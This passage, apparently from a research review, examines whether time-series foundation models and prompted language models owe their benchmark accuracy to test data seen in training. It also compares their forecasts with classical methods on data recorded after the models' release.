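These networks are tiny compared with a modern language model. Perhaps the shapes that most series share are few enough for a small network to store. Today's training collections may also be too narrow for a larger network to benefit. Wen and colleagues have some evidence that variety still helps. A version of their model trained on a wider set of blends had 1.4% lower MASE on TIME, whose test data neither version had seen. But the wider set was also larger and covered more domains, so it's unclear which difference produced the gain.

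## How much of the accuracy comes from test series seen in training?

Overlap between training and test data has greatly inflated some scores, but it probably explains only a small part of the best time-series foundation models' lead over simple baselines. Its effect on the accuracy of prompted language models is less certain, because developers rarely publish the training text and the models have memorized some public series in detail.

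Having a test series in the training data raises a model's score only if the model memorises the series and the memory makes its forecast more accurate. Memorising means retaining something about those particular values, not just how such series usually behave. A model can retain nothing specific from a series that appears once in training, or it can retain the values but fail to match them to a test input that is rescaled and unnamed. Finding a benchmark dataset in a training corpus therefore shows only that the model could have memorised it.

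### Could GPT-3 have remembered LLMTime's test series?

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-3's training data, so Gruver and colleagues could not check whether it contained their benchmarks. They argued that memorisation was unlikely because the training data probably contained nothing like LLMTime's rescaled and spaced digits, even if it contained the original numbers. They also pointed out that language models mostly memorise text that occurs many times, and they doubted that these datasets did.

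The formatting is good evidence against word-for-word recall, because sales of 500 that have become `5 0` no longer match any table on the web. But rescaling preserves the shape of a series, which a model could in principle recognise. The argument about repetition fails for the best-known series, such as the textbook airline data.

Gruver and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on three series recorded after September 2021, when its training data ended. These were hourly traffic in Istanbul in May 2023, the daily share price of the chipmaker TSMC in 2022, and Turkey's daily electricity figures for 2022. Each series had between 246 and 366 observations, and the last 30 were the test set. GPT-3 matched or beat the baselines on all three, as measured by log likelihood.

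This shows that GPT-3 can forecast competitively without having seen the answers, but not how much memory contributed to the scores on the older benchmarks. The ninety test values amount to only three results, because neighbouring values in one stretch of a series tend to be high or low together. A method exactly as good as its closest rival would beat it on all three one time in eight. The series are also not very demanding tests. Thirty hours of traffic covers little more than one daily cycle, and hardly any method can forecast a share price better than by repeating its last value.

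To estimate how much memory contributed, the researchers would have needed to compare GPT-3's margin over the baselines on many old series with its margin on many new series of the same kinds. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove more generally, in *The Memorization Problem*, that if the sample from after the training cutoff is small, statistical tests cannot reliably distinguish forecasting skill from undetected memorisation. They recommend basing the main analysis on the new data if there is enough of it, and not relying on it as a robustness check if there isn't. Yin and colleagues' tests on random functions and 2025 share indexes add to the evidence that LLMTime works without memorised answers, but they don't measure how much memory contributed to the older scores either.

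### What language models remember about the economy

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic and financial figures by name and date, such as the S&P 500's close on a particular day. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so they could compare its answers for dates before and after that.

| Request to GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | Average error of 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
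| Monthly change in US payrolls (from October 2014) | Average error of 0.00% | 97% |
| S&P 500, daily close | Average error of 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, with the two previous closes in the prompt | Average error of 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Same request, direction of the day's move | 81% correct | 54% correct |

GPT-4o had memorised these series. The samples after the cutoff are fairly small (17 months for the economic series and about 300 days for the index), but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

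The requests that include the two previous closes are the most relevant, because a forecaster also gets recent values. For the S&P 500, the average error was only slightly lower before the cutoff. An index usually moves by less than 1% in a day, so repeating the previous close already gives a small error. For the Nasdaq, the average error was higher before the cutoff, 1.06% compared with 0.92% after it. But GPT-4o got the direction of the Nasdaq's move right 69% of the time before the cutoff and 52% of the time after it. A model can therefore use memorised values while its average error looks normal, so MAE or MASE alone is not a reliable way to detect memorisation.

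Instructing a model to ignore what it saw in training does not work. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, it still correctly identified, for 98% of later quarters, whether GDP growth exceeded 2.5%. Removing names and dates isn't reliable either. Given the transcript of an investor call with names, numbers and dates removed, GPT-4o identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. Failure to recall a series doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it, since a different prompt might succeed, so recall tests give only a lower bound on memorization.

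These series are among the most widely published, and the prompts included their names and dates. LLMTime's prompts include neither, so the findings matter more for methods such as TimeReasoner and LSTPrompt, which supply one or the other. The findings are weak evidence about obscure series, such as the oil temperature of an electrical transformer in China.

Recall must also affect the forecast to raise a score. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that measures how likely the model is to recall which direction a value moved, then uses a regression to check whether its forecasts are more predictive where recall is stronger. If they are, memory is probably contributing. The test needs only the model's outputs, so it could be applied to prompted forecasters whose training text is secret.

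### Few datasets are new to every model

Developers of time-series models are more open about their training data, which makes overlap easier to trace. Meyer and colleagues reviewed the papers for 22 models and found 401 datasets used for training or testing. Only 6% of them, about 24, were absent from every model's pretraining and fine-tuning data.

Each team trained on a different selection of datasets, so a test dataset may be in one model's training data but not in another's. The 94% figure therefore doesn't mean that 94% of any one model's test data are contaminated, but the differences in training data make it hard to compare models fairly. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on Australian electricity demand, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot, so scores on that dataset can't fairly compare all four.

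Overlap is harder to find when the same dataset has several names. One set of electricity records is called "Electricity", "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014" in different collections. The same data can also appear at different sampling rates. The Chronos corpus includes solar power from every US state at two sampling rates, and GIFT-Eval tests on Alabama's solar power at four. Meyer and colleagues count this as overlap, which seems right, but it doesn't count under the fev-bench rules.

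Meyer and colleagues also collected cases in which overlap seems to have distorted a published comparison. In one benchmark, three test datasets had been in the training data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. They report that the overlap gave these models a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best models without it. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that the other models' error was 47% to 184% higher, which would make the overlapping models' error 32% to 65% lower. This reading fits their statement elsewhere that overlap has led to test scores more than 50% better. On datasets without overlap, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

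Even on that reading, the comparison is between different models on different datasets, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. The same is true of a second case, in which Chronos had trained on the Spanish energy data used to test it. Its sMAPE was 4.9, compared with 8.1 for the best competitor that wasn't a foundation model. This result doesn't show how well Chronos would have done without training on that data.

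### Retraining without the overlapping data

A better comparison keeps the architecture and changes the training data. Aksu and colleagues, who built GIFT-Eval, trained a new version of Moirai on a corpus that excluded the benchmark's data and compared it with the original. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, the original's mean absolute percentage error averaged 8 percentage points lower over short horizons, 15 over medium ones and 29 over long ones. The original's advantage also grew with model size, from 4 points for the small model to 13 for the base model and 34 for the large one.

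These averages are less reliable than they look. In Meyer and colleagues' table, six pairs of values for the M_DENSE dataset are identical to six for hourly Seattle traffic, presumably because of a copying error. About a third of the average gap over long horizons comes from a single comparison, in which the large model's error on M_DENSE was 0.49 with the overlap and 1.69 without it. On taxi data over medium horizons, the original Moirai did slightly worse at all three sizes. The clearest evidence comes from Seattle traffic at five-minute intervals, where the original did better in all nine comparisons. Over medium horizons, the large model's error there was 0.33 with the overlap and 0.85 without it.

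Accounts also differ on what the original Moirai was trained on. Meyer and colleagues describe the overlap as test data, but Yang and colleagues say it was the benchmark's training splits, which would hold earlier values from the same datasets. If Yang and colleagues are right, the original may have learned the patterns in Seattle's traffic without being trained on the test values. The two versions were also trained on different corpora, so other differences in the data could have contributed.

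Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled version with their plain transformer, changing only the part of the training data made by blending real series. The "clean" set had 4 million blends and excluded everything that overlapped with GIFT-Eval. The "leaky" set had 10 million, some of them made from datasets that also supply 23 of the benchmark's 97 test cases.

The leaky version scored better than the clean version on the whole benchmark, with a relative MASE of 0.696 against 0.712 and a CRPS of 0.480 against 0.483. If the entire difference came from the 23 overlapping cases, the leaky version's error on those cases would have been about 9% lower by MASE and 3% lower by CRPS. On the other 74 cases, the gap narrowed and the clean version was slightly ahead on CRPS, as expected if some of the gain came from overlap.

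The leaky set is also larger and more varied. It gave slightly better results even on the TIME benchmark, which overlaps with neither set, so part of its advantage on GIFT-Eval may be a real improvement in forecasting. The overlap was also fairly mild, because the test datasets' series were mainly blended with other series before the model was trained on them.

### Learning the answer from other series

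Indirect overlap, where the training data includes related series from the test period, can also make a forecast more accurate. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024. A model trained on bus, road and train ridership had to forecast metro ridership, which it had never trained on. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data stopped at the start of the test period. When the other series continued through the test period, the model learned from them what happened on the days it had to predict, and its error was 248, or 43% lower.

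Madrid is close to a worst case, because nearly all the training series moved with the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore also tested a much smaller overlap. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indexes, and tested it on the S&P 500 in 2020. One version was trained on indexes that ended in December 2019, and the other on indexes that continued to the end of 2020, including the market crash early that year. Less than 1% of the second version's training values came from the overlapping period, but over ten runs its error up to 1 May averaged about 12% lower than the first version's, and it was lower in eight of the runs. After that date, the two versions were equally accurate.

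Meyer and colleagues attribute the gain to the shared timing of the crash, but the version trained on later data may have done better because it had learned what a crash looks like, which would be legitimate. The version whose training data stopped in 2019 had index data only from 2015 onwards, so it had never trained on a stock market crash of that size. Adding an older crash, such as the one in 2008, to both training sets would help to separate the two explanations.

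### Rain gauges inside and outside the Chronos corpus

In the rainfall study described earlier, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of direct overlap between training and test data on a released model, without retraining it. They took 300 windows from 2010 to 2014 from American gauges in the published Chronos training files, each with 512 days of context and 64 days to forecast. After converting the units, they matched 299 of the windows to the training files value by value. They left out the last window because the files were missing one of its days. For comparison, they took 300 windows from the same years at neighbouring gauges not listed in the training corpus.

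Rainfall data suit this test in one respect, because past rainfall is a very poor predictor of which days will be wet a month later. A model that had memorized the actual record should therefore be much more accurate than one that had not.

Because MASE barely changed between models on these data, Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is the loss that Chronos minimises in training:

$$\text{CE} = -\sum_{t}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

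Cross-entropy is low when the model gives high probability to what actually happened. It was higher for gauges in the training corpus than for the others, but it would have been lower if training on a gauge had helped. For the version of Chronos with 46 million parameters, the averages were 139.7 for gauges in the corpus and 134.7 for the others.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The gauges in the corpus might simply be harder to forecast, which could hide a benefit from memory. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the difficulty of each window without using a model:

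$$d = \frac{\text{average rainfall per day over the 64 days to forecast}}{\text{average day-to-day change over the 512 days of context}}$$

This is the MASE that a forecast of no rain would get. It was about 5% higher for the gauges in the corpus. The researchers then fitted a regression:

$$\text{CE} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{in corpus}] + \gamma\,d + \varepsilon$$

γ measures how much cross-entropy rises with difficulty, and β is the remaining difference between gauges in the corpus and gauges outside it. A negative β would suggest that training on a gauge helped. For the 46-million-parameter model, adjusting for difficulty reduced the gap from 5.0 to 3.2 (95% interval −6.5 to 12.9), but it was still positive, whereas memory of the training gauges would make it negative.

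The end of that interval with the largest benefit from memory, −6.5, is 4.8% of the average for gauges outside the corpus. This limit ranged from 4.8% to 5.2% across four sizes of Chronos, and from 5.2% to 5.7% when the researchers accounted for nearby gauges recording the same storms. A gap of 4.8% would mean that Chronos gave each observed value about 10% more probability, on average, than it would have without the overlap.

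The adjustment works only if difficulty affects cross-entropy roughly linearly and the two groups do not differ in any other important way. To check the result without the regression, Yang and colleagues ran five versions of Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama, whose published corpora do not list these gauges. All five also did worse on the gauges in the Chronos corpus, so those gauges are probably harder. Comparing Chronos with these models gave a similar limit of 5.8%.

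The study could not reliably detect a small effect. A true gap would have to be 11.5% of the average for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That figure depends only on how noisy the data are. The limit of 5% to 6% is lower because it also depends on the result, which favoured the gauges outside the corpus. If the true advantage from overlap were 7%, a study this noisy would often fail to detect it, but it would rarely find a gap this far in the opposite direction.

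### How many exposures does memorisation take?

To find out when overlap would matter, Yang and colleagues inserted rainfall windows into a new training set a known number of times and continued training six models on it. The inserted windows were exact copies, near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99 to the original, or blends with another series. They counted a window as memorised if the model's fit to it improved clearly more than its fit to windows it never trained on. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which memorisation of each type became detectable.

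| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | Never | Never |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 (8 in a finer test) | Never | Never |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 10 (9 in a finer test) | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | One isolated result |
| Moirai, small | Never | Never | Never |

"Never" means not within 320 exposures. The main experiment started at 10 exposures, so only the two finer tests cover smaller numbers. Neither model in those tests showed a detectable effect after a single exposure, but with only ten windows per condition, the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

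Chronos's original training repeated the rainfall data far less often than this. Yang and colleagues estimate that it included each day of a gauge's record about 1.2 times, not counting blends, and almost never repeated a 576-day window exactly. Memorisation was probably also easier in the planted experiment, because the copies made up 19% of the training set and came last in training. These differences explain why the released Chronos models show no sign of having memorised the gauge records.

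TimesFM is more of a concern because indirect overlap could affect its scores even on series that its developers had carefully left out. It memorised exact copies quickly and also learned from near-duplicates and blends. According to its published training schedule, it went through its corpus several times.

### Why one variable and one corpus are not enough

Yang and colleagues looked for other datasets that would allow the same comparison and found none. They needed a corpus that contained an identifiable part of a larger archive, comparable records from the same years that were not in the corpus, and files detailed enough to match individual values. Only Chronos and daily rainfall met all three conditions. They could also check only lists of datasets to confirm that the neighbouring gauges were absent from the corpus, so an unlisted copy would weaken the comparison.

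A further limitation is that the rainfall dataset is very large, so Chronos could plausibly have memorised a small dataset without memorising any of this one. When Chronos's training procedure makes blends, it is equally likely to select each of the 28 training datasets, whatever their size. The rainfall dataset holds about 235 million daily values, so each value comes up rarely. By the same arithmetic, each value in a dataset one hundredth the size would have appeared in training about 120 times. Those appearances would be in excerpts with different starting points, which may be harder to memorise than identical windows, but 120 is well above most of the thresholds in the table.

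### Why some estimates are large and others small

| Evidence | Comparison | Advantage with overlap | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark case in Meyer and colleagues | Overlapping models against the best others | Probably 32% to 65% lower MSE | The models themselves |
| Madrid transport | Related series through the test period, or only before it | 43% lower MAE | Amount of recent training data |
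| Moirai retraining | Original against a version without the benchmark's data | 8 to 29 percentage points | The rest of the corpus |
| S&P 500 in 2020 | Other indexes through the crash, or only before it | About 12% lower MAE | Whether training included a crash |
| Wen and colleagues | Leaky against clean blends | 2% lower MASE, under 1% lower CRPS | Number and variety of blends |
| Yang and colleagues | Gauges in the corpus against their neighbours | None detected, below about 5% to 6% of cross-entropy | The gauges' difficulty, partly adjusted for |

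The estimates measure the effect of removing different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the rainfall study, the neighbouring gauges recorded many of the same storms, and Chronos had trained on weather from the same country and years. That improved forecasts for both groups of gauges, so comparing them measures only the extra benefit of training on a gauge's own record. The retrained Moirai may have lost much more than the test values, including the earlier history of the same datasets and familiarity with that kind of data.

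Model size may also help explain why Moirai gained so much from overlap in the retraining comparison but did not memorise planted windows even after 320 exposures. Yang and colleagues could test planted copies only on the small Moirai, because training the large one was unstable. The small version also gained the least from overlap in the retraining comparison, at 4 points. A large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset is much more likely to memorise it than a small model trained on each value once.

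Part of the difference comes from the choice of metric. Squaring errors exaggerates gaps, so a 32% to 65% lower MSE corresponds to a typical error (RMSE) only 18% to 41% lower. A percentage of cross-entropy doesn't convert into a percentage of forecast error. Meyer and colleagues collected their benchmark cases because the overlap had caused trouble, so those cases are unlikely to be typical.

I trust Wen and colleagues' result most as a guide to a whole leaderboard, because it comes from one architecture with mostly the same training data. An effect of 1% or 2% is small next to the lead that good models have over seasonal naive. Even models trained only on generated series, which had no real data to memorise, beat that baseline by 17% or more. But a 1% or 2% effect is as large as many of the gaps between the leading models, so overlap between training and test data could easily decide which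 model ranks first.

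## Does the advantage survive on data recorded after training?

The advantage mostly survives, but its size depends on the domain and the baseline. On data recorded after their release, most time-series foundation models still beat the seasonal naive baseline. They clearly beat classical methods on some series but only match them on others, such as US economic data and asset price volatility. The largest gains are on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of one leading model family's training data. Part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the domain, though there is little evidence for this.

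### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave thirteen forecasting methods the history of each series up to 1 January 2026 and scored their forecasts of later values. Four were classical: seasonal naive, Theta, AutoARIMA and AutoETS (automatic exponential smoothing). Three were trained on the history of the dataset they forecast: LightGBM, which combines decision trees, and two neural networks, LSTM and N-BEATS. The other six were pretrained models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families.

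The series come from five domains and form seven groups. There are 500 series each of daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views, 300 of hourly weather, 379 of hourly air quality, 46 from the Danish electricity grid and 29 of daily exchange rates. The table gives the lowest MASE for each type of method.

| Group | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, daily | 0.928 (AutoARIMA) | 0.870 (N-BEATS) | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) |
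| Page views, weekly | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 (LSTM) | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) |
| Page views, monthly | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 (LSTM) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) |
| Weather | 1.191 (AutoARIMA) | 1.093 (N-BEATS) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) |
| Air quality | 1.024 (AutoARIMA) | 0.903 (N-BEATS) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) |
| Electricity | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 (N-BEATS) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) |
| Exchange rates | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 (N-BEATS) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) |

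Pretrained models had the best average rank across the series in five of the seven groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, but its lead over the pretrained models was not statistically significant. No method was clearly best on exchange rates.

On weather and air quality, pretraining helped less than the lead over classical methods suggests. Chronos-2's error on air quality was 13% lower than AutoARIMA's but only 1% lower than N-BEATS's. AutoARIMA fits each series separately, while N-BEATS learns from all the series in a group, so much of the gain seems to come from learning across series, which is possible without pretraining. On daily page views, however, TimesFM-3 was 21% ahead of N-BEATS.

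All the forecasts start on the same date, which matters most for the hourly groups because their horizon is only 48 hours. The tests on weather, air quality and electricity therefore cover only 1 and 2 January. People use electricity differently on New Year's Day, and the models received only the previous twelve weeks of hourly data, which contain no earlier New Year's Day. Theta's win on electricity could be specific to those two days. Repeating the test from many starting dates would show whether it is.

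### TimesFM-3 came out too late

Jain and Sen announced TimesFM-3 after the test period had begun, so its release date cannot rule out training on the test values. Excluding it hardly changes the results. The lowest errors on daily and weekly page views would then be 0.695 and 1.089, both from TimesFM-2.5, which Google released in September 2025. In the other five groups, Chronos-2 already had the lowest error of the pretrained models. *Foundation or Formula?* reports that TimesFM-3's documented Wikipedia data end in November 2023, so it probably had not trained on the test values.

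### Why are the gains largest on page views?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first tested whether the gains depended on how seasonal or noisy each group of series was. They measured seasonality and spectral entropy, which is low for a regular cycle and close to 1 for noise. Neither explained the gains. Page views and exchange rates were about equally noisy, yet pretrained models beat the best classical method by 17% to 28% on page views and had no detectable advantage on exchange rates. Weather was the most seasonal group, but its gain was a moderate 12.5%.

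The models' training data fit the pattern better. TimesFM's developers say page views make up most of its training data, with roughly 100 billion time points at hourly to monthly intervals. The test values are newer, so TimesFM-2.5 can't have memorised them, but it had already learned from a large amount of the same kind of data. For example, when a film release multiplies a page's traffic overnight, a model that has learned from thousands of similar spikes can estimate how quickly interest will fade, which a method fitted only to that page's recent history usually can't do.

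Page views might suit all pretrained models, so the researchers also ranked the six pretrained models against one another on every series. The TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on page views, but only 0.09 places better on the other four domains.

Comparing models on the same series controls for difficulty. If an unpredictable event triples every model's error on a page, each MASE triples but the models' ranking stays the same. The difficulty of the series therefore can't explain why TimesFM's lead over Chronos is larger on page views.

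The researchers go further and argue that any property of the series cancels out, which is too strong. If TimesFM's architecture handled sudden spikes better than Chronos's, it would rank higher on page views without having trained on them. The air-quality data allow a rough check because they are also spiky. Among all thirteen methods, TimesFM-2.5's average rank on air quality was 5.89, slightly behind Chronos-2's 5.76, but on daily page views it was clearly ahead, with 4.64 against 5.29. This favours familiarity as the explanation and doesn't depend on TimesFM-3, although hourly pollution and daily page views differ in many other ways.

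The effect is also modest. Its rank-biserial correlation is −0.13, which means that if we picked one page-view series and one other series at random, TimesFM's advantage would be greater on the page-view series about 56% of the time. If there were no difference between the two groups, this would be 50%.

The *p*-value below 0.00001 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it reflects the large number of series, and all 1,500 are page-view series from a single domain. The researchers also don't establish how much Wikipedia data the Chronos models trained on. They describe the result as an association, and one familiar domain is not enough to show that training on page views caused TimesFM's lead.

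### Generated series and recent economic data

The generated series in *Foundation or Formula?* come from nine processes at four lengths, which gives 36 scenarios. The paper compares 12-step forecasts from TimesFM-3 with those from five classical methods: seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and a combination of the last three.

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 scenarios, and one of the five classical methods did in the other 20. Each classical method won at least one of those 20, so no single one did as well as the five together. AutoARIMA was the only classical method that TimesFM-3 did not clearly beat. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9.

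Two of the processes exposed weaknesses in the model or the metric. One simulated demand for a product that sells nothing in about 70% of periods. TimesFM-3's MASE was at least 22% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. Always predicting zero gave an even lower MASE, even though a shop that used that forecast to order stock would keep running out.

The other was a growth curve that levels off. When the researchers extended the horizon to 48 steps, they gave TimesFM-3 long series that had already flattened near 200, and it forecast a fall to 128. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline.

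TimesFM-3 may have learned some of these processes from its artificial training series. At similar levels of difficulty, its advantage over AutoARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on the three processes that no classical method assumes. This learning could explain the difference, but so could AutoARIMA's use of the wrong model for those processes.

The same researchers also forecast 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest MASE, 0.540. TiRex and the classical combination each scored 0.556. TimesFM-3 scored 0.607, partly because it extended a few recent movements too far, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than seasonal naive, but did not differ significantly from any other method.

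TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during that test period, so the researchers also calculated scores for just the months from November 2025 onward. AutoARIMA was still first, with 0.722, and TimesFM-3 had 0.857, ahead of only the naive baselines. All these forecasts start in December 2024, so another starting date could produce a different order. Still, these results provide no evidence that pretraining beats a good classical method on economic data.

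### Carbon emissions from Nordic electricity

In the Nordic test described earlier, Nicolaysen compared the foundation models' 96-hour forecasts of carbon intensity (emissions per unit of electricity) with those of a seasonal ARIMA model and a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Both baselines came from an existing forecasting system, with their settings unchanged.

| | Foundation models | Seasonal ARIMA | Decision trees |
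|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (361 starting days) | 6.2% to 6.4% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| After Timestral's release (14 starting days) | 8.0% to 8.5% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

The figures are average percentage errors across nine price zones. Nicolaysen also checked whether the foundation models' lead shrank on the newer data, as it would if training on 2025 values had inflated it. The lead shrank by at most 0.39 percentage points, and no change passed the threshold set in advance. But the check used only 14 overlapping forecasts, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

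The newer data also had problems. Carbon intensity in one zone was constant, so nearly every method forecast it perfectly. In another zone, more than half of the hourly values were missing and had to be filled in.

Besides pretraining, the foundation models had the advantage of longer inputs. For each forecast, they received the previous 8,192 hours, or about 11 months. The ARIMA model estimated its parameters from older data and then received only the previous 45 days. A fairer comparison would give the baselines as much recent history.

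### Volatility and a specialised formula

Brini (2026) runs a harder test in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*. Realised volatility measures how much a price moved during a day, calculated here from its changes every five minutes. The models were probably trained on little or no data of this kind. The papers that introduced them do not report any realised volatility in their training data, and where Brini could calculate the share of financial and economic series, it was no more than about 1%.

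Brini compared nine foundation models with eight econometric ones on 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, predicts the logarithm of volatility from volatility on the last day and its averages over the last week and month:

$$\log\hat\sigma_{t+1}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\sigma_t+\beta_2\log\sigma_{\text{week}}+\beta_3\log\sigma_{\text{month}}$$

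The score, QLIKE, compares the actual variance *v* (volatility squared) with the forecast $\hat v$:

$$\text{QLIKE}=\frac{v}{\hat v}-\log\frac{v}{\hat v}-1$$

A perfect forecast scores 0. Forecasting half the actual variance scores 0.31 and forecasting double scores 0.19, so the measure penalises underestimating risk more than overestimating it.

The table shows QLIKE relative to Log-HAR for five of the models. A value below 1 means the foundation model did better. "New data" means data recorded after the model's weights file last changed, which is the latest its training could have ended.

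| Model | 1 day ahead, all data | 1 day, new data | 22 days ahead, all data | 22 days, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 1.005 | 0.988 | 1.030 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.997 | 1.030 | 1.149 | 1.091 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.006 | 1.183 | 0.989 |
| Moirai-2 | 1.039 | 1.056 | 1.260 | 1.085 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 1.065 | 1.083 | 1.180 | 1.010 |

TTM, the smallest model, with fewer than a million parameters, was the only one to beat Log-HAR at all three horizons (1, 5 and 22 days), by 1.1% to 1.6%. This lead disappeared at 1 and 5 days when Brini corrected every model for forecasting too low a variance on average.

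To test for memorisation, Brini measured whether each model's forecasts got worse on the newer data relative to those of four econometric models that use only the previous 1,000 days. The comparison accounts for changes in the market, which would affect both groups. The change was not significant in any of the 27 tests (nine models at three horizons), but some of the new periods were short, with only 83 trading days for TimesFM-2.5.

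There is therefore no sign that memorisation inflated the scores, but the models had little advantage to begin with. On the new data, not even TTM clearly beat Log-HAR, a formula with three inputs. Pretraining did compare well with training a network from scratch. An LSTM trained on each asset's own history had a loss 5% higher than Log-HAR's at one day and about 20% higher at the longer horizons.

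### What live benchmarks have found

*TS-Arena* (2025) introduces a live benchmark covering 186 series of electricity prices, demand and generation from Germany, Finland and the United States. The published results for 2025 come from a simulation of live forecasting, in which the researchers made the forecasts afterwards but let each model compete only from its release date.

Chronos-Bolt was already public, so its results cover the whole year. The base version had a MASE of 0.723, 26% lower than seasonal naive's 0.975. Newer models took part in fewer rounds, which makes their average errors hard to compare, so *TS-Arena* ranks models with Elo ratings. These depend only on which of two models had the lower error in rounds that both entered. Chronos-2 ranked first with a rating of 1289, and seasonal naive had 922. On the usual chess scale, Chronos-2 would be expected to have the lower error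 in about 89% of their shared rounds. The confidence intervals of the leading models overlap, so their order is uncertain. Both versions of VisionTS++, which is also pretrained, ranked below seasonal naive.

The baselines were only naive forecasts and simple averages. Theta or AutoARIMA would have been more informative, given Theta's result on Danish electricity. Energy is also a common domain in training data, so these results are weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar domains.

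Other live benchmarks could add evidence. *Impermanent* (2026), the GitHub benchmark mentioned earlier, is designed to track whether model rankings stay stable over time. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores a model only on observations that become available after the model joins the benchmark.

### Are pretrained models overconfident?

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's tests, Moirai-2's 80% ranges contained the outcome 71% of the time on average, Chronos-2's 72% and TimesFM-3's 74%. Theta's contained it 89% of the time and AutoARIMA's 85%. On average, the pretrained models were overconfident and the classical ones too cautious. The researchers conclude that this holds in every domain, but it doesn't hold in every group. For example, TimesFM-2.5's ranges contained the outcome 82% of the time on daily page views, and AutoARIMA's only 72% on weather.

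Other tests were more favourable to pretrained models. In Nicolaysen's comparison, the three foundation models' ranges contained 81% to 84% of outcomes after Timestral's release. In *Foundation or Formula?*, TimesFM-3's ranges contained an average of 80% to 83% of outcomes at each series length, but coverage was far too low in some scenarios and far too high in others, varying from 58% to 92%. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend on the data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures may also partly reflect their single starting date, because one unusual day can put hundreds of series outside their ranges at once.

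A range can contain almost every outcome and still be too wide to be useful. On daily page views, AutoARIMA's ranges contained 96% of outcomes, but its weighted quantile loss was 0.547, worse than TimesFM-3's 0.207. However, a range that is too narrow can leave a hospital with too few free beds, so the hospital should check a model's coverage on its own data before relying on it.

### Does familiarity count against generalisation?

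Testing a model on familiar domains can make it look more general than it is. Benchmarks make this worse because they use public data, which is also the easiest data for developers to collect for training. A model's average score over such domains is weak evidence of how well it would forecast for a factory whose sensor readings resemble nothing in the training data.

The case for counting gains from familiarity is that pretraining is meant to teach a model how a kind of series behaves so that it can forecast new values. This is also a form of generalisation, because the model has to forecast new pages and new events. Classical methods benefit from familiarity too, but a person supplies it. For example, researchers designed Log-HAR around what they knew about volatility, which is accepted practice.

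Both arguments are reasonable, but one concerns usefulness in a familiar domain and the other concerns transfer to a new one. Evidence of transfer has to come from unfamiliar domains, and so far it is mixed. Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 had a larger lead over seasonal naive on Haugland and colleagues' industrial sources than on the familiar ones, but seasonal naive is a weak baseline on the industrial sources. On volatility, the foundation models had almost no lead over a strong baseline. Pretrained models can apparently make reasonable forecasts in an unfamiliar domain, but there is little evidence that they beat a good method designed for it.

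### The missing experiment

Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that the decisive test would sort domains by whether each model's disclosed training data include them. One could analyse the results with a regression:

$$\log E_{m,s}=a_m+b_s+\beta F_{m,s}+\varepsilon_{m,s}$$

*E* is the error of model *m* on series *s*, $a_m$ reflects the model's overall skill, and $b_s$ reflects the difficulty of the series. *F* is 1 if the model trained on the series' domain and 0 otherwise. A β of −0.1 would mean that familiarity lowers error by about 10%.

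This works only if the models trained on different domains. If all of them had trained on page views, the regression could not separate the benefit of familiarity from page views being easy to forecast. The best design would include some domains that only TimesFM trained on and some that only Chronos trained on. If each model beat the other on its own domains, familiarity would be the likely reason. If TimesFM did better on both sets, it would probably be the better model overall.

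The test would need series from dozens of domains, because even a thousand series from one domain show the effect only in that domain. It would also need strong classical baselines and several starting dates, all after the models' release. The main obstacle is that developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail.

Researchers could avoid that obstacle by training the same model several times, leaving out a different domain each time. This should be feasible, because Wen and colleagues matched the leading models with a plain transformer trained on public and generated data. To measure the effect of familiarity directly, researchers could train one version with older page views and one without, then compare their errors on new page views.

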